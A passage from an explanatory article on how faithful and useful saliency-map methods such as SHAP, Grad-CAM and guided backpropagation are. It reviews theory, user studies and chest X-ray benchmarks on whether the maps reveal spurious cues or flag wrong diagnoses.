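The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are useless for a typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a range of baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models.

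They then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

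The image results are weak evidence against heat maps. The questions were about single pixels, ten per image, but users normally care about regions. The SHAP software also hid groups of pixels together to save time, so it had little chance of getting individual pixels right.

In theory, the plain gradient has an advantage for small enough changes, because it measures exactly how the output responds to them. But it isn't always a good explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of a piecewise constant function, whose gradient is correct but uninformative because it is zero almost everywhere, whatever the function's values are. Guided backpropagation lacks the plain gradient's advantage because it changes the gradient.

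A defender can also reply that Shapley values measure the average effect of replacing a feature with its baseline value, and were never meant to predict the effects of small changes. The second assumption allows the model to behave in any way between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input. This reply partly protects the theory, but it doesn't help the many studies that use SHAP for recourse or to look for spurious features.

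### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For spurious features, they pick $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ and check whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

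$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs detect an effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels. By the same reasoning, 100 pixels would need about $10^{40}$ runs.

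A user can avoid this computation by asking a narrower question. Replacing the whole watermark with plain background takes one extra run and shows exactly how that replacement changes the output. This test can't rule out that some other pattern in the same place would also change the output, but it may be enough for someone who suspects that the network relies on the watermark.

### Correlated features and retrained models

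*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, which is that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Here, "complete" means that the ranking decides between every pair of features, not that the attributions add up to the output. The proof was checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

Suppose two features carry the same information, and two equally accurate networks, trained from different random starting points, each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each network, so it can't be stable across them. The paper suggests averaging the attributions over many trained models. The correlated features then get roughly equal scores, and the random variation shrinks in proportion to the number of models, but the average no longer shows which feature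 any single model used. The instability affects Grad-CAM as much as SHAP, and it isn't a fault when the aim is to explain one particular network.

### What the axioms do rule out

The axioms still exclude some serious errors. With a fixed baseline or marginal removal, a part of the image that can't affect the output gets a score of exactly zero. In the VGG16 network whose output couldn't be affected by the bottom of the image, exact Shapley values would have been zero for every patch inside that area, but Grad-CAM highlighted part of it.

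Guided backpropagation lacks this guarantee too. If a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in two hidden units and subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero, but guided backpropagation gives $x$ a score of 1 whenever $x$ is positive.

Completeness rules out a blank map when the image and the baseline have different outputs. Grad-CAM can produce one, as an earlier example showed. Completeness also prevents the maps for two classes from being identical unless both outputs change by the same amount from the baseline to the image. Guided backpropagation has no such constraint. Grad-CAM can satisfy completeness before its final ReLU, but only when attributing the output to activations, not to input pixels.

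In practice, how well this protection holds depends on the estimator. Permutation sampling gives an ignored patch a score of exactly zero, even after a single order, because revealing the patch never changes the output. KernelSHAP fits all the scores together, so with a limited sample of masks it can give an ignored patch a small nonzero score by chance. The guarantee also covers only whole players, so a segment that lies partly in a region that can't affect the network's output will spread its score over the pixels in that region too.

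## Do the maps help people judge a model?

Saliency maps have helped people a little in some experiments, but not enough for them to judge reliably whether a prediction is right. People who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated a classifier's accuracy slightly better than people who saw guided backpropagation maps. When people didn't already know what was wrong with a model, maps made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. On chest X-rays, convincing maps often accompany wrong diagnoses.

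### The original Grad-CAM studies

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with crowd workers when they introduced Grad-CAM. In the first, they chose photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object and made a separate map for each kind. They asked 43 workers which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time for Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% for deconvolution and 44.44% for guided backpropagation.

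Workers guessing between two objects would be right 50% of the time, so guided backpropagation didn't help them, as one would expect if its maps look nearly the same for every class. Multiplying those maps by the Grad-CAM map did help. But the workers only had to recognise what a map highlighted, so the test didn't measure how faithful the maps were to the model.

The second experiment measured trust. In each trial, 54 workers compared a map from AlexNet with one from VGG-16, the more accurate network. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not use the predictions to tell which network was better. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

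Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better model. However, they tested only one pair of networks, so a worker who preferred VGG-16's maps for any reason, such as their sharpness, would have seemed to judge reliability well. The result is also hard to reconcile with the randomisation tests, in which Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed when the network's later layers were randomised, so workers might well have rated a partly random VGG-16 similarly.

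Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked when answering questions about photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs. This correlation is better than chance but weak, and it measures the maps' plausibility to people, not their faithfulness to the model.

Selvaraju and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, trained on the top 250 image search results for each word. It did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number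 of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

In this case the map gave the researchers a useful lead, but it couldn't have confirmed the problem by itself. A face highlighted on the map could mean that the network used gender, age or the absence of a surgical mask. The evidence for gender came from the pattern of errors, the counts in the training data and the improvement after retraining. Comparing the error rates for men and women would probably have exposed the bias without a map.

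### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether maps help people predict how well a classifier works. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each participant saw only one kind of map: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which here scored segments of the image.

Each participant judged a ResNet-50 classifier on 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network would label correctly. They then predicted which of six more images it would get right.

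| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM's advantage in estimating accuracy was statistically significant against both alternatives. For single images, it was significant only against LIME, and the difference of three percentage points is about two of the 72 images. Part of the advantage may come from how the maps were displayed. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them, though the original always appeared directly above.

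The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test images were typical, someone who predicted that the network would get every image right would have made fewer mistakes than the participants did. Yet after two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. The three groups also didn't differ significantly in trust or satisfaction with the explanations.

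Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures, but participants gave the best estimates with Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues also looked at whether people gave better estimates for classes whose maps scored better. They found this for guided backpropagation and LIME on the deletion measure, and for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on the localisation measure. In other cases, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, participants gave better estimates when Grad-CAM's maps were less stable under small changes to the image.

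They conclude that these measures can't replace studies with users. That seems right, but the individual associations are weak evidence because they depend on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If a class's objects are easy to locate, its accuracy may also be easy to guess, whatever the map looks like.

Kares and colleagues also suggest, on evidence they call inconclusive, that guided backpropagation may be more appropriate for audits where faithfulness is essential. But its maps hardly depend on the class, so they wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know why a network chose one label over another.

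Earlier results were mixed too. Kares and colleagues describe an experiment by Colin and colleagues in which Grad-CAM helped people predict one classifier's answers but not two others'. They also cite a review in which Rong and colleagues found that trust increased in only about half of the studies comparing explanations with no explanation or with random ones. An increase isn't necessarily good, since people should trust a bad model less.

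### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Developers often use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a sign of a particular class. They then added the cue to images that a network had placed in other classes, and counted the network as flawed if it switched more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

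In the part of the study with people, 200 participants judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

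| | No warning, sound model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, sound model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because participants didn't clearly reject the flawed model. With a warning, only the explanation based on named concepts led them to reject it. This conclusion is slightly harsh on the maps. When people saw SmoothGrad maps, their median rating was one point lower for the flawed model than for the sound one, with or without a warning. It was no lower when they saw only predictions. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, though a rating of 3 would not keep a flawed model out of use.

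The participants didn't see guided backpropagation, but Adebayo and colleagues tested it separately with an automatic comparison. Using X-rays of children's hands, they measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the hospital's tag, with 1 meaning identical. For a network that relied on the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.81 and the other gradient methods 0.65 to 0.67. For a network that ignored the tag, it still scored 0.61, compared with 0.46 to 0.56 for the others. It was therefore the best at marking a tag the network used, but also the most likely to mark one the network ignored. A tag has sharp edges, which guided backpropagation tends to draw whether or not the network uses them. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

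A false alarm of this kind is a failure of the map. If a user looks only at images without a tag, the map can't be blamed for missing the cue, because even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to make maps for images that contain the suspected cue, using the class associated with it, which is possible only if the user already suspects a particular cue.

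*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. However, a score can show that a set of maps contains information about a cue without showing that a person would notice it.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Chest X-rays are a good test case because radiologists have marked where findings appear in several large public collections. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others, who knew which findings were present, set a human standard for the maps by drawing their own outlines and marking the most representative point of each finding.

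Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best of the combinations tested, but it did worse than the radiologists. Its overlap with the reference outlines was 24.0% lower on average, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as expected when a 14-by-14 grid is stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, its overlap was more than twice the radiologists', so the human standard was uncertain for some findings.

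The network's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether its maps highlighted the right place. It was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues point out that such results can't show whether the map or the model is at fault. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, even a faithful map will get a low score. A bad map of a good network also gets a low score, so a developer who always blamed the model would sometimes reject a good network.

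A good score can be misleading too. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on networks that detected collapsed lungs or pneumonia. For comparison, they averaged the radiologists' markings over the training and validation images and used this average map for every patient. For collapsed lungs, the scores of Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from that of the average map. For pneumonia, the average map scored better than all three. The average map contains no information about the network or the patient, but it scores well because these conditions tend to appear in similar places.

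The other tests checked whether maps changed when the network's weights were randomised and whether they agreed between separately trained networks. Every method failed at least one test. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions, located both conditions best, but its maps changed too little after full randomisation. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. For the two guided methods, this fits the evidence that they depend on the early convolutional layers, which Arun and colleagues also randomised.

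Disagreement between the maps from different networks is weaker evidence against a method, since equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match, but they consider some consistency desirable. They advise users who need to locate the abnormality to train a network for that task. Such networks did better than all eight methods on both conditions.

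### Convincing maps on wrong diagnoses

A doctor looking at a heat map usually wants to know whether to believe that particular prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps can help with this. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then applied them there and at sites in California and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so the study had many errors on which to test the maps.

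On 520 findings from the California site, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. The rate for radiologists was 88.8%. The DenseNet used global average pooling, so averaging the gradients can't explain its misses. The misses could come from the map's coarse grid, from cells that respond to tissue elsewhere, or from the network relying on something other than the finding.

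Chapagai and colleagues then measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, to see whether correct findings had more sensible maps than wrong ones. For the DenseNet at the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct finding had a more concentrated Grad-CAM map than a randomly chosen wrong one 48.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The network's confidence was higher for the correct finding 64.6% of the time.

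In Hanoi the map became somewhat informative, at 61.8%, but confidence was still better, at 68.5%. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's reported findings there reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%, and doing the same at the training hospital slightly increased it. Combining the map with confidence improved error detection negligibly at best when the rule for combining them came from the training hospital.

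Even a faithful map could fail in this way. If a network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour, an accurate map highlights the shadow, which lies in the chest just as a tumour would. Other errors, such as a badly placed cut-off, don't show up in a heat map. At the California site, the DenseNet still ranked patients well, but its detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% because its cut-off no longer suited the new images.

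SHAP maps did no better. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per site, the corresponding figures for the DenseNet were 45.4% at the training hospital and 55.6% in Hanoi. These maps came from a gradient-based estimator that worked on single pixels, so the result may not apply to Shapley values for larger regions. Chapagai and colleagues also scored each map only by its concentration on the chest and did not ask radiologists to use the maps, though a radiologist might notice that a highlighted spot doesn't look like a tumour. Selvaraju, Kares, Adebayo and their colleagues did not test SHAP in their experiments with people, so those results don't show whether it would help.

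Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, found a similar pattern with Integrated Gradients on X-rays from the same Vietnamese collection. They examined 1,528 maps from three networks. When a network named the wrong condition, its map often highlighted a real abnormality, and more of the map's score lay on abnormal regions than they would expect by chance. They also classed one of the networks as "attentive" rather than "blind" to 51.4% of the findings it missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. They warn reviewers not to treat overlap with a marked abnormality as evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

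### Clinicians who see the maps

The few results on clinicians are not encouraging. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which adding Integrated Gradients maps to a model's predictions did not further improve how clinicians read eye scans for diabetic damage. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which advice from a systematically biased model harmed clinicians' decisions, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm.

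Neither result shows that the maps were unfaithful, because a clinician may misread an accurate map or have too little time to study it, and a bias such as overdiagnosing older patients may not correspond to any one region of the image. Arun and colleagues note that ophthalmologists and optometrists in another study rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, but clinicians' approval isn't evidence of faithfulness either.
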